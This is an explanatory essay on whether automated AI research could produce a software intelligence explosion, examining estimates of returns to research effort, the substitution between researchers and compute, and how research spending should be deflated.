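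Besides experiments, that remainder includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. It is also a share of spending, and experiments often leave chips idle between runs or after failures, so their share of the calculations performed is probably lower. More importantly, the split between the two uses of compute does not show how much compute contributes to research relative to people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would require knowing experiment compute as a share of all research spending, including salaries.

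The forecast combines training and experiment compute into one total, which works if both grow at the same rate. According to Whitfill and colleagues, it also works when growth rates differ, as long as experiment compute equals r times training compute. With r near one, that requires a roughly even split. The nine-to-one split is far from even, so the forecast depends on equal growth, which single-year estimates cannot confirm.

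### How fast experiment compute grows

No company publishes its experiment compute year by year, so modellers use broader data series. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also improved, so its computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of the two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million.

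OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly than its total compute. About 74 percent of its compute spending went to R&D in 2024, and Epoch AI puts the 2025 share at roughly half. If the shares of spending match the shares of compute, R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold while the total quadrupled. If efficiency tripled, dividing its log growth by that of total compute gives an r of 0.79, while using R&D compute gives 1.10. A modeller who uses the lower figure in a forecast with automated labour is counting the chips that serve ChatGPT's users as research effort.

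Worldwide AI chip capacity is a looser proxy for experiment compute. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and Cunningham and colleagues use this series to set the growth of experiment compute at roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI's more recent data show that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate. Experiment compute could still grow faster than total capacity if companies shift chips from customers to research, or more slowly if customer demand keeps rising.

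### Progress that appears only at large scale

Compute may also affect how progress itself is measured. A widely used estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. Tadepalli cites this study for a 6,930-fold gain; a later revision puts the total at 3,360-fold.

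The researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. They removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the move to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. With generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

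They then trained models of increasing size and compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If this trend is extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the switch to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, accounts for another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain.

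In these results, the measured growth in software efficiency depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same design, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word (a "mixture of experts"), with more compute every year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, although nobody has invented anything new, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

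If modellers credit researchers with gains that came from training existing designs at larger scale, their estimate of r will be too high for a forecast with fixed compute. In the earlier example, efficiency triples while the number of researchers doubles, which gives an r of 1.59. The tripling is 1.10 log points of progress. If 0.49 of those log points, equivalent to growth of 63 percent a year, came from larger scale, new ideas contributed only 0.61 and r falls to 0.88. The size of this correction is hypothetical because it depends on the baseline, but it is large enough to change the forecast from accelerating progress to fading progress.

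The extrapolation is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model in 2023, and a small error in how LSTMs improve with scale would change the totals considerably. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to training data, and their account stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Even so, their experiments already show a difference between small and large scale within the range they tested.

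Their finding doesn't directly support the compute-only model, because it concerns the scale of the training run, T, whereas the model's research input is experiment compute, X. It also undermines the equation Y = F(A × T), which treats efficiency as the same at every scale. But training scale may still affect how much experiment compute researchers need. An improvement that only helps at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so researchers may need large experiments to find it. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on this as mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research could improve the extrapolation.

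### Could researchers redirect their search?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the standard equation, in which capability equals A × T, is wrong. To show how much could depend on this, they consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but then raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers on fixed hardware might produce excellent algorithms but have no computer large enough to benefit from them.

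But they also propose a different explanation for the historical pattern. Companies expected to have far more compute each year, so they had more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers could look for the second kind instead, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. Under this explanation, rapid software progress on fixed hardware remains possible.

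A company that stopped adding compute today would still have an enormous stock of chips, and a new design as good as the transformer would immediately deliver its full large-scale gain on them. But the benefit of older inventions would stop growing automatically, and the company would have to find the new design with a fixed budget for large experiments.

Nobody has tested how well researchers would do if they searched for methods that work under a fixed compute limit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade at the smallest scales, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. That is discouraging, but the best-funded researchers were not trying to improve small training runs in those years. An r estimated from that period describes a search for methods that exploit growing compute, so it could be too high or too low for a search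 under a fixed limit.

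## Researchers and compute combined: estimates from four AI companies

The compute-only model leaves out the people AI research also needs. A model with both inputs has to specify how well one can substitute for the other. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, it might design its experiments so much better that research would speed up enormously, or most of the new researchers might have to wait for computers. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures where research lies between these extremes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ for AI research, and their two estimates imply opposite forecasts.

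### A function with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu keep the Jones equation but make effort depend on experiment compute (X) and cognitive labour, which is human researchers plus automated labour (L + N):

R = [(1−α) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + α × (L+N)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the weight on labour. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ is the same for every mix of inputs. Doubling both inputs always doubles effort. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches one, the function approaches the weighted product from the previous section, X^(1−α) × (L+N)^α. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

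Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries, so the example below gives labour a weight of 0.33 and compute 0.67. The calculation for OpenAI in the previous section gave labour 0.67 and compute 0.33. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
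|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 4.6 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 16 | 1,100 |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so a hundredfold increase in labour gives 1/(0.67 + 0.33/100), or 1.49. Unlimited labour gives 1/0.67, which is also 1.49 to two decimal places, so a hundredfold increase already provides nearly all the benefit of extra researchers. But in the column for doubled labour, the three values of σ give similar results.

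Now suppose that AI does the cognitive labour, so labour grows in proportion to software efficiency while hardware stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which progress accelerates without limit, which can be restated in terms of r, the returns to research effort. If σ is above one, labour eventually dominates the function and effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so r must exceed the usual threshold of 1. If σ is exactly one, effort rises only as A^α, so r must exceed 1/α, which is about three in this example. If σ is below one, effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. In that case, a human team of constant size would also produce unlimited acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

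Even if labour and compute are substitutes, acceleration may not start immediately. With σ = 2 and r = 1.59, effort must rise at least as fast as A^0.63 for growth to speed up, but at the starting mix of labour and compute it rises only as A^0.33. Effort reaches the required rate after labour has grown about 12-fold.

### Reading σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. Let w be the cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. A company that minimises costs chooses its inputs so that the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of effort. For the constant-elasticity function, that implies

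ln(X/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the company uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher, which is 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5 and four times as much at σ = 2. Plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of relative prices should give a line with slope σ. Whitfill and Wu leave out automated labour because they assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025.

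Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (These years add up to 25 observations, although the main regressions use 27.) They built each series as follows:

- **Headcount** comes from PitchBook, a financial data company, and includes all staff.
- **Wages** come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which report total spending on staff. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated researchers' pay from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
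- **Compute prices** are rental rates for the chips that each company probably used, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and its H100 in 2024, adjusted for how many calculations a dollar buys.
- **Experiment compute** is one third of training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and summed training compute over each company's notable models. If a company released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure.

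### Two estimates on opposite sides of one

The baseline version uses the equation above and compares each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the slope. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version, which Whitfill and Wu call "frontier experiments", starts from the idea that larger models need larger tests. Its input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs:

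E = x × X/T

T is training compute, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. Replacing X with E in the production function adds training compute to the regression:

ln(X/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labour is nearly useless without more experiments.

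Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Baseline σ | Frontier σ |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
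| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The main standard errors rise to 0.66 and 0.42 when simulations account for guesswork in the data, but one 95 percent range is still entirely below 1 and the other entirely above it. Statistical noise in this sample therefore matters much less than the choice between the two versions, although standard errors from only four companies are unreliable.

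The instrument in the fifth row addresses the possibility that a third factor raised both researchers' pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu use only the part of the change in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers predict. These wages are a strong predictor in the baseline version but a borderline one in the frontier version, where the usual test statistic is 9.9, just below the customary minimum of 10.

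The last row is the only baseline estimate below one. It treats better software as a further fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months. But if software makes each hour on a chip do more, the effective quantity of compute also grew faster, and the check as described adjusts only the price. Adjusting the quantity too would raise the estimate to roughly 1.5, judging by the growth rates that the first and last rows imply, and would preserve the baseline finding that researchers and compute are substitutes.

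### Why the result reverses

Suppose a company's wages and staff stay constant while the price of compute falls to a tenth and the company's experiment compute rises 100-fold. In the baseline version, compute per researcher rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ = ln 100/ln 10 = 2.

If training runs also grew 100-fold, an experiment of frontier size would use 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it would cost ten times as much. The company could still run as many of these experiments per researcher as before. Because that number did not change when the price rose tenfold, σ is zero.

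Spending on compute rose tenfold in both calculations. In the baseline version, compute became cheaper and the company bought far more of it, as one would expect if labour and compute were substitutes. In the frontier version, the company paid much more for the same quantity, as one would expect if labour could not replace experiments. If experiment compute had risen only tenfold, spending on it would have stayed constant and both versions would have given a σ of one.

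The result therefore depends heavily on how experiment compute grew, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. By setting experiment compute to a third of training compute, they assume that the number of frontier experiments never changed, except through x. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The level of the ratio is also doubtful, because in Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024, all other R&D compute was nine times that of final training runs, not a third. The two sources probably draw the line between training and research differently. A change in the ratio over the decade would bias σ, but a constant error would not.

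The assumption also weakens the main argument for the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on prices. But they measure experiment compute as training compute divided by three, so training compute is on both sides of the equation. Once the regression controls for it, only headcount is left to explain. The coefficient would therefore generally change even if the baseline were correct, and the frontier version's close fit (98 percent of the variation) is not strong evidence for that version.

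The baseline also has problems. Headcount includes sales and support staff, whose share has probably changed. Companies may also have spent more on compute because investors gave them more money, or because they could not hire good researchers fast enough, rather than because chips became cheaper. Nearly every variable rises over time, so these explanations are hard to separate with only 27 observations.

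### Evidence from factories

Before these estimates, the argument relied on evidence from other industries. Epoch AI researchers cited a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which estimated σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing at 0.7. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Tom Davidson quotes and disputes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

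Davidson reconstructs the argument as a limit on speed. With complements and fixed compute, even unlimited labour can raise effort only to a ceiling, which equals the weight on compute raised to the power −σ/(1−σ). He gives both inputs a weight of 0.5 and treats the ceiling on effort as a ceiling on the pace of progress. The weights make a large difference:

| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with 0.67 on compute |
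|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 55 |

With equal weights, economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He argues that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose better ideas and remove inefficiencies throughout the software. Manufacturing data may overstate the bottleneck, because a washing machine factory has no close equivalent to a small-scale experiment. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

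This estimate of σ is based on an intuition about maximum speed, which comes from reflection and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurement. It also depends on equal weights. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89. Davidson also recognises that a sceptic could accept a low limit, which for the manufacturing estimate is about fivefold with equal weights.

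His objection to the extrapolation is harder to answer. In studies of other industries, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the earlier example, doubling labour raised effort by 20 to 29 percent for every σ from 0.5 to 2. Data from that range are little help in predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase, and nobody has tested whether σ stays constant over so large a change.

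Forethought adds that estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher σ. One explanation, from Jones, is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years, but only if there are research methods that need little compute. Davidson lists several candidates, including better use of small experiments and software tools built around existing models. If any one of these can go far enough, progress could continue even if the others hit bottlenecks.

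Manufacturing data also describe changes in the number of workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster, not just more numerous. A smarter researcher may get more from the same experiment, while adding average researchers may not have that effect. This is a good reason not to apply a headcount-based σ directly to AI. But a function that counts identical workers leaves out the quality of labour, so it cannot be used to measure how large the effect is.

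A σ slightly below one would matter mainly late in an explosion. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold if σ is 1 and 10-fold if σ is 0.83. A 100,000-fold increase raises it 316-fold if σ is 1 and 20-fold if σ is 0.83. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will, despite the bottleneck, at some point multiply effective training compute (physical compute times efficiency) by at least 100,000 in less than a year.

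### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The ceiling assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Forethought rejects this assumption, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. It can also run twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs double, and since the constant-elasticity function doubles whenever its inputs do,

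F(A × X, A × N) = A × F(X, N)

Research effort now rises in proportion to efficiency at any σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1, even if labour and compute are perfect complements.

The reply is that useful experiments become more demanding at the same pace. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for experiments, its largest training run uses another 100 units, and a useful test needs one percent as much compute as that run. The company can run 100 tests. After efficiency doubles, a test of the old model's capability needs only half a unit, so the company could run 200 of them. But the next frontier run still uses 100 units, now to train a more capable model, and one percent of that is still one unit, so the company can still run only 100 useful tests. In the formula for E, efficiency multiplies both X and T and cancels out. Chan and colleagues agree that better algorithms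 alone do not remove this kind of bottleneck.

The company could avoid the need for larger tests for a while by holding capability constant. If it used each gain to train the same model with less compute, T would fall and the number of frontier experiments would rise. The company would have more automated researchers, but they would be no more capable. It could later use this larger workforce to develop a more capable model, but it would then need larger tests again.

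Both positions are extreme cases of one relationship, in which the number of useful experiments on fixed hardware rises as A^s. In Davidson's argument s is one, and in the frontier version it is zero. If the inputs are complements, experiments eventually limit effort, so effort rises as A^s and an explosion requires s × r to exceed one. With an r of 1.59, s would have to exceed 0.63. Extrapolation from small runs can raise s, but only if it keeps improving. A constant x makes experiments more plentiful from the start but does not make their number grow, which is why Whitfill and Wu find that the size of x does not affect their conditions.

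Forethought argues from history that s is not near zero. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck if the number of experiments that could be run also fell at the companies responsible for the progress. It may not have fallen there, because those companies' share of the world's compute was growing. If it did, Whitfill and Wu were wrong to assume that the number stayed constant, and their frontier estimate of σ is probably too low.

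On the other side, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains appear only at scale. However, an advance that required a large experiment at the time may require only a small part of a company's compute now. For s to be near zero, the smallest informative experiment must keep growing in proportion to the largest training run, and the team's findings do not establish that.

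Better software may also help the two inputs unequally. Experiments mostly involve training models, while automated researchers run on inference compute. If training efficiency improves more slowly than inference efficiency, experiments become the scarce input even if they never need to get larger. The difference would shrink if research shifted towards experiments that mostly run existing models, for example to generate data.

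### Measuring substitution directly

More recent work has not settled the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". In a METR research note (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for several bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy, and lets it vary from 0 to 0.83. That range excludes Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so its σ describes how well AI can replace human researchers across tasks. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of its simulations, but this result does not account for a possible bottleneck from experiment compute.

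Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but they expect it to be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With the weights used earlier and no duplication of work, doubling researchers alone would increase progress by 20 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 29 percent if σ is 2, so managers would have to estimate precisely enough to tell these apart. The proposal to use AI labour in the experiment instead of people looks more promising. A company can give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another far more easily than it can hire a hundred times as many people, and at that ratio the predicted gains are 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5 and 16-fold if σ is 2.

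## Research effort measured in money

Combining people and compute in one function requires a value for σ, which nobody has estimated precisely. Measuring effort in dollars avoids this problem, because researchers and chips both have prices. But a dollar buys a different amount of research each year, and correcting for changing prices can move r across the threshold.

### Spending divided by wages

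In the best-known correction, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory pays 100 researchers $100,000 each and spends another $10 million on equipment. Dividing the total of $20 million by the wage gives 200 effective researchers, so the equipment counts as the 100 extra researchers the same money could have hired.

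They divide research spending by wages rather than consumer prices because, in the theory they are testing, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. In a growing economy the same researchers cost more every year, so spending rises even when no one is hired. Dividing by the wage removes that increase. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives similar results.

Measuring effort by spending also weights researchers by pay. If a field hires its best people first and pays later recruits less, they add less to measured effort. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main calculations, although they also try 0.75. The argument fails if companies bid up pay for the same people. If a laboratory doubles every salary, it has no more talent, but dividing its spending by the average graduate's wage makes its staff look twice as large.

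The wage series records the average income of American men with a degree, and the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If so, the wage for a given level of ability rose faster than the series, and research effort grew more slowly than measured.

Measured growth in research spending, like growth in headcount, depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues add up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and find that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. When they count only the part of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, the increase is 8-fold. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, because Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Chip density grew by about 0.35 log points a year throughout, and dividing that rate by the growth rate of effort gives an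 r of 5.1 for the main measure, 7.3 for the narrower one and 2.6 for Intel.

The data from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 0.32 for the whole US economy. But as with headcounts, Erdil and colleagues found no evidence in the data that measured effort drives productivity.

### GATE's software budget

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, uses investment in software research as R in the Jones equation, without dividing it by wages. Epoch AI chose total investment to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and argues that this choice becomes more suitable as AI takes over research.

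The model starts from software research spending of $5 billion a year at the beginning of 2025. (One heading in the paper gives $10 billion, but the text, parameter table and calculations all use $5 billion.) To estimate this spending, Epoch AI began with a report of about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019, assumed that the field now has 50,000 researchers, and multiplied by an assumed salary of $100,000. It allows for a fivefold error in either direction.

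The total covers only pay, on the grounds that researchers currently drive most algorithmic progress. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about as much on R&D compute in 2024. The undercount does not affect the model's initial rate of progress, because Epoch AI adjusts the constant multiplier in the equation to match present growth. But it understates the cost of faster progress, since a tenfold increase in research spending costs an extra $45 billion a year from a base of $5 billion and an extra $90 billion from a base of $10 billion.

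The exponent λ is 0.14, the product of two numbers:

λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The 0.4 describes how progress responds to research labour, so doubling labour speeds up progress by 32 percent. Epoch AI took it from the chess estimate by Erdil and colleagues and describes it as a figure for human labour, although the chess data are counts of tests. The 0.35 describes how much labour money buys, so 10 percent more spending brings only about 3.4 percent more labour. Epoch AI's documentation for the model attributes this to "price effects", presumably because extra demand for researchers raises their pay, but cites no evidence for the number. The two multiply because labour rises as spending to the power 0.35, and the pace of progress rises as labour to the power 0.4.

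With an exponent of 0.14, doubling spending speeds up progress by 10 percent, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 140 times the spending. In the main calculations of Bloom and colleagues, doubling spending at constant wages doubles the speed. Some of the difference arises because Bloom and colleagues remove wage increases before applying the exponent, while *GATE* includes price effects in the exponent. But a fixed value of 0.35 makes sense only while the money buys the same kind of input. If companies spend it on chips that run AI researchers, chip prices become the relevant ones, and a guess about the market for human researchers no longer applies.

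The 0.35 also creates confusion about r. Epoch AI set the other exponent, β, to 0.32 by dividing 0.4 by 1.25, the returns (r) it took from the software estimates of Erdil and colleagues. The returns to money are then 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. This fits the paper's reasoning that a doubling of spending brings only 0.35 of a doubling of labour, since 0.35 × 1.25 is also 0.44. The online documentation instead lists 1.25 as the returns while keeping λ at 0.14, which requires a β of 0.11. If research spending tripled every year and software stayed far from its limits, efficiency would eventually grow about 1.6-fold a year with the paper's values and about fourfold with the documentation's.

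### Why cost shares can serve as weights

Cunningham and colleagues combine three inputs into an index of research effort: human researchers (L), experiment compute (X) and the inference compute that runs AI systems doing research (K). They weight each input by its share of total cost.

The justification assumes, as Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ do, that companies minimise costs, so the last dollar adds the same amount of effort whichever input it buys. Suppose compute takes 67 percent of the budget. Buying one percent more of every input costs one percent of the budget and, with constant returns to scale, raises effort by one percent. Buying one percent more compute alone costs 0.67 percent of the budget and, because each extra dollar adds the same effort, raises effort by 0.67 percent.

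In symbols, let q_i be the quantity of input i and p_i its price. At the lowest cost, every input satisfies

p_i = μ × ∂R/∂q_i

where μ, the cost of one more unit of effort, is the same for all inputs. Multiplying both sides by q_i gives the spending on input i. Dividing by total spending gives its cost share, S_i, and μ cancels:

S_i = (∂R/∂q_i × q_i) / Σ_j (∂R/∂q_j × q_j)

With constant returns to scale, the sum in the denominator equals R (a result known as Euler's theorem), so

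S_i = ∂R/∂q_i × q_i/R

The right side is the elasticity of effort with respect to input i, meaning the percentage rise in effort from one percent more of that input. Effort growth is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each multiplied by its elasticity, and therefore

g_R = S_L g_L + S_X g_X + S_K g_K

Assuming constant returns does not restrict the model, because R is an index without natural units and λ can capture any diminishing returns to the whole bundle of inputs.

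The formula's main advantage is that it holds at any value of σ, so a modeller needs only the current cost shares and growth rates to calculate current effort growth.

The shares also make little difference to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They put the growth of both staff and experiment compute at threefold a year, or 1.10 log points, and assume that inference was too small a part of spending to matter. The weighted average is therefore 1.10 whatever the shares are. Software efficiency also triples each year in their calculation, so r is one. They use this r to work out how much AI must contribute to research before progress sustains its own acceleration.

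A threefold rise in staff is the top of the range they cite, and a doubling is the bottom. If staff only doubled, and pay made up a third of costs, effort growth would be 0.33 × 0.69 + 0.67 × 1.10, or 0.96, and r would be 1.14. Changing the estimate of efficiency growth affects r more. They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across all stages of development rises tenfold a year, and combining that with their effort growth would give an r of 2.1.

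### The deflator problem

The same index can come from total spending, without separate counts of people and chips. Spending is the sum of price times quantity over all inputs, so its growth has two parts:

g_spending = Σ S_i g_(price of i) + Σ S_i g_i

The second sum is effort growth, g_R. It equals the growth of spending minus the first sum, which is the average growth of input prices. Economists call a price index used in this way a deflator.

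Cunningham and colleagues warn that no existing deflator suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. An example with assumed figures shows how much this matters. Research spending triples in a year, which is 1.10 log points. Wages rise by 10 percent, or 0.095 log points, and the price of compute falls by 0.3. Compute makes up 67 percent of costs and pay the other 33 percent. The average change in input prices is then

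0.33 × 0.095 + 0.67 × (−0.3) = −0.17

and effort growth is 1.10 + 0.17, or 1.27. Dividing spending by wages alone gives 1.10 − 0.095, or 1.00. The last column assumes that efficiency also triples.

| Deflator | Effort growth (log points) | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Wages only | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| All input prices | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Compute prices only | 1.40 | 0.79 |

Calculating from quantities gives the same result as the third row. If spending on each input triples, staff grow by 1.00 log points (2.7-fold) and compute by 1.40 (fourfold), so the weighted average is 0.33 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.40 = 1.27. Deflating the whole budget by wages treats both inputs as if they had grown 2.7-fold, although two thirds of the spending went to compute, which quadrupled.

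In this example spending and efficiency grow at the same rate, so r is below one whenever input prices fall on average. With these cost shares, a fall in compute prices of about five percent a year is enough to outweigh the rise in wages. The wage deflator causes less error in industries where equipment is a small part of research costs or its price changes slowly.

Like any r estimated on all inputs, these values are too high for a forecast in which only labour grows. With labour's weight at 0.33, η × r starts at only 0.29 for the full price index. Wage-deflated spending is particularly easy to misuse in such a forecast. It includes spending on compute but is expressed in researchers, so readers may wrongly assume that automated researchers could replace all of it.

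The right price index is harder to construct than the example suggests. A company that pays 50 percent more per researcher may be hiring better people, which buys more research, or outbidding rivals for the same people, which only raises the price. Treating the whole 50 percent rise as a price increase would lower effort growth in the example from 1.27 to 1.17 and raise r to 0.94. Compute poses a similar problem because a company may pay for a chip in one year and use it for several. The purchase price then overstates the cost of research in that year and understates it in later years.

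### If companies do not minimise costs

Cost shares equal elasticities only if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that shares are still informative when companies don't, because they show what each company believes about the productivity of its inputs. This is a weaker claim, since those beliefs can be wrong. A company may also know that it needs more chips but be unable to get them. Then an extra dollar of compute would add more effort than an extra dollar of pay, and compute should have a weight above its cost share.

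Misjudging the weights has a limited effect on r as long as the inputs grow at similar rates. If the last dollar of compute is twice as productive as the last dollar of pay, compute's weight rises from 0.67 to 0.80, effort growth becomes 1.32, and r falls from 0.87 to 0.83. If the last dollar of pay is twice as productive instead, r rises to 0.91. Labour would need a weight above 0.76 for r to exceed one. Misjudged weights matter much more when one input grows far faster than another.

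Which costs to include is also uncertain. Pay is estimated to account for a third of the cost of developing models, but that cost includes final training runs as well as research. Leaving those runs out would raise labour's share. Companies also pay outside firms for training data. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input to AI capabilities, separate from research effort, so a modeller has to subtract data purchases from total spending before applying their formula. They found very few estimates of the size of these purchases.

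### When cost shares change

A weighted average with fixed weights works for small changes, but cost shares change as prices and quantities change, and the direction depends on σ. In the example, researchers become about 0.4 log points more expensive each year relative to compute. If σ is 0.5, companies buy somewhat more compute per researcher, but not enough to offset its falling price, and compute's share of costs drops from 67 to 43 percent after five years. If σ is 2, they buy so much more compute that its share rises to 94 percent over the same period. Updating the shares every year would solve the problem for past data, but companies haven't published enough to do this. Denain and Wu's figures for R&D compute, for example, cover only one year per company. For a forecast, the modeller still has to assume a value of σ.

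Automation would make the shares change much faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's statement does not give the size of that share. Suppose that inference rose from 0.05 to 5 percent of research spending while its quantity grew 100-fold (4.6 log points), and that all other inputs grew at a rate of threefold a year (0.55 log points in six months). Effort then grew by 0.55 log points with the initial shares as weights, 0.75 with the final shares, and 0.65 with the average of the two, which is the usual compromise.

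Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference for research, or how fast that spending grows. Leaving this spending out is reasonable for their estimate of r, because the efficiency trend they use dates from 2024, before coding agents became common. It is much less reasonable for measuring effort in 2026. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the paper's calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

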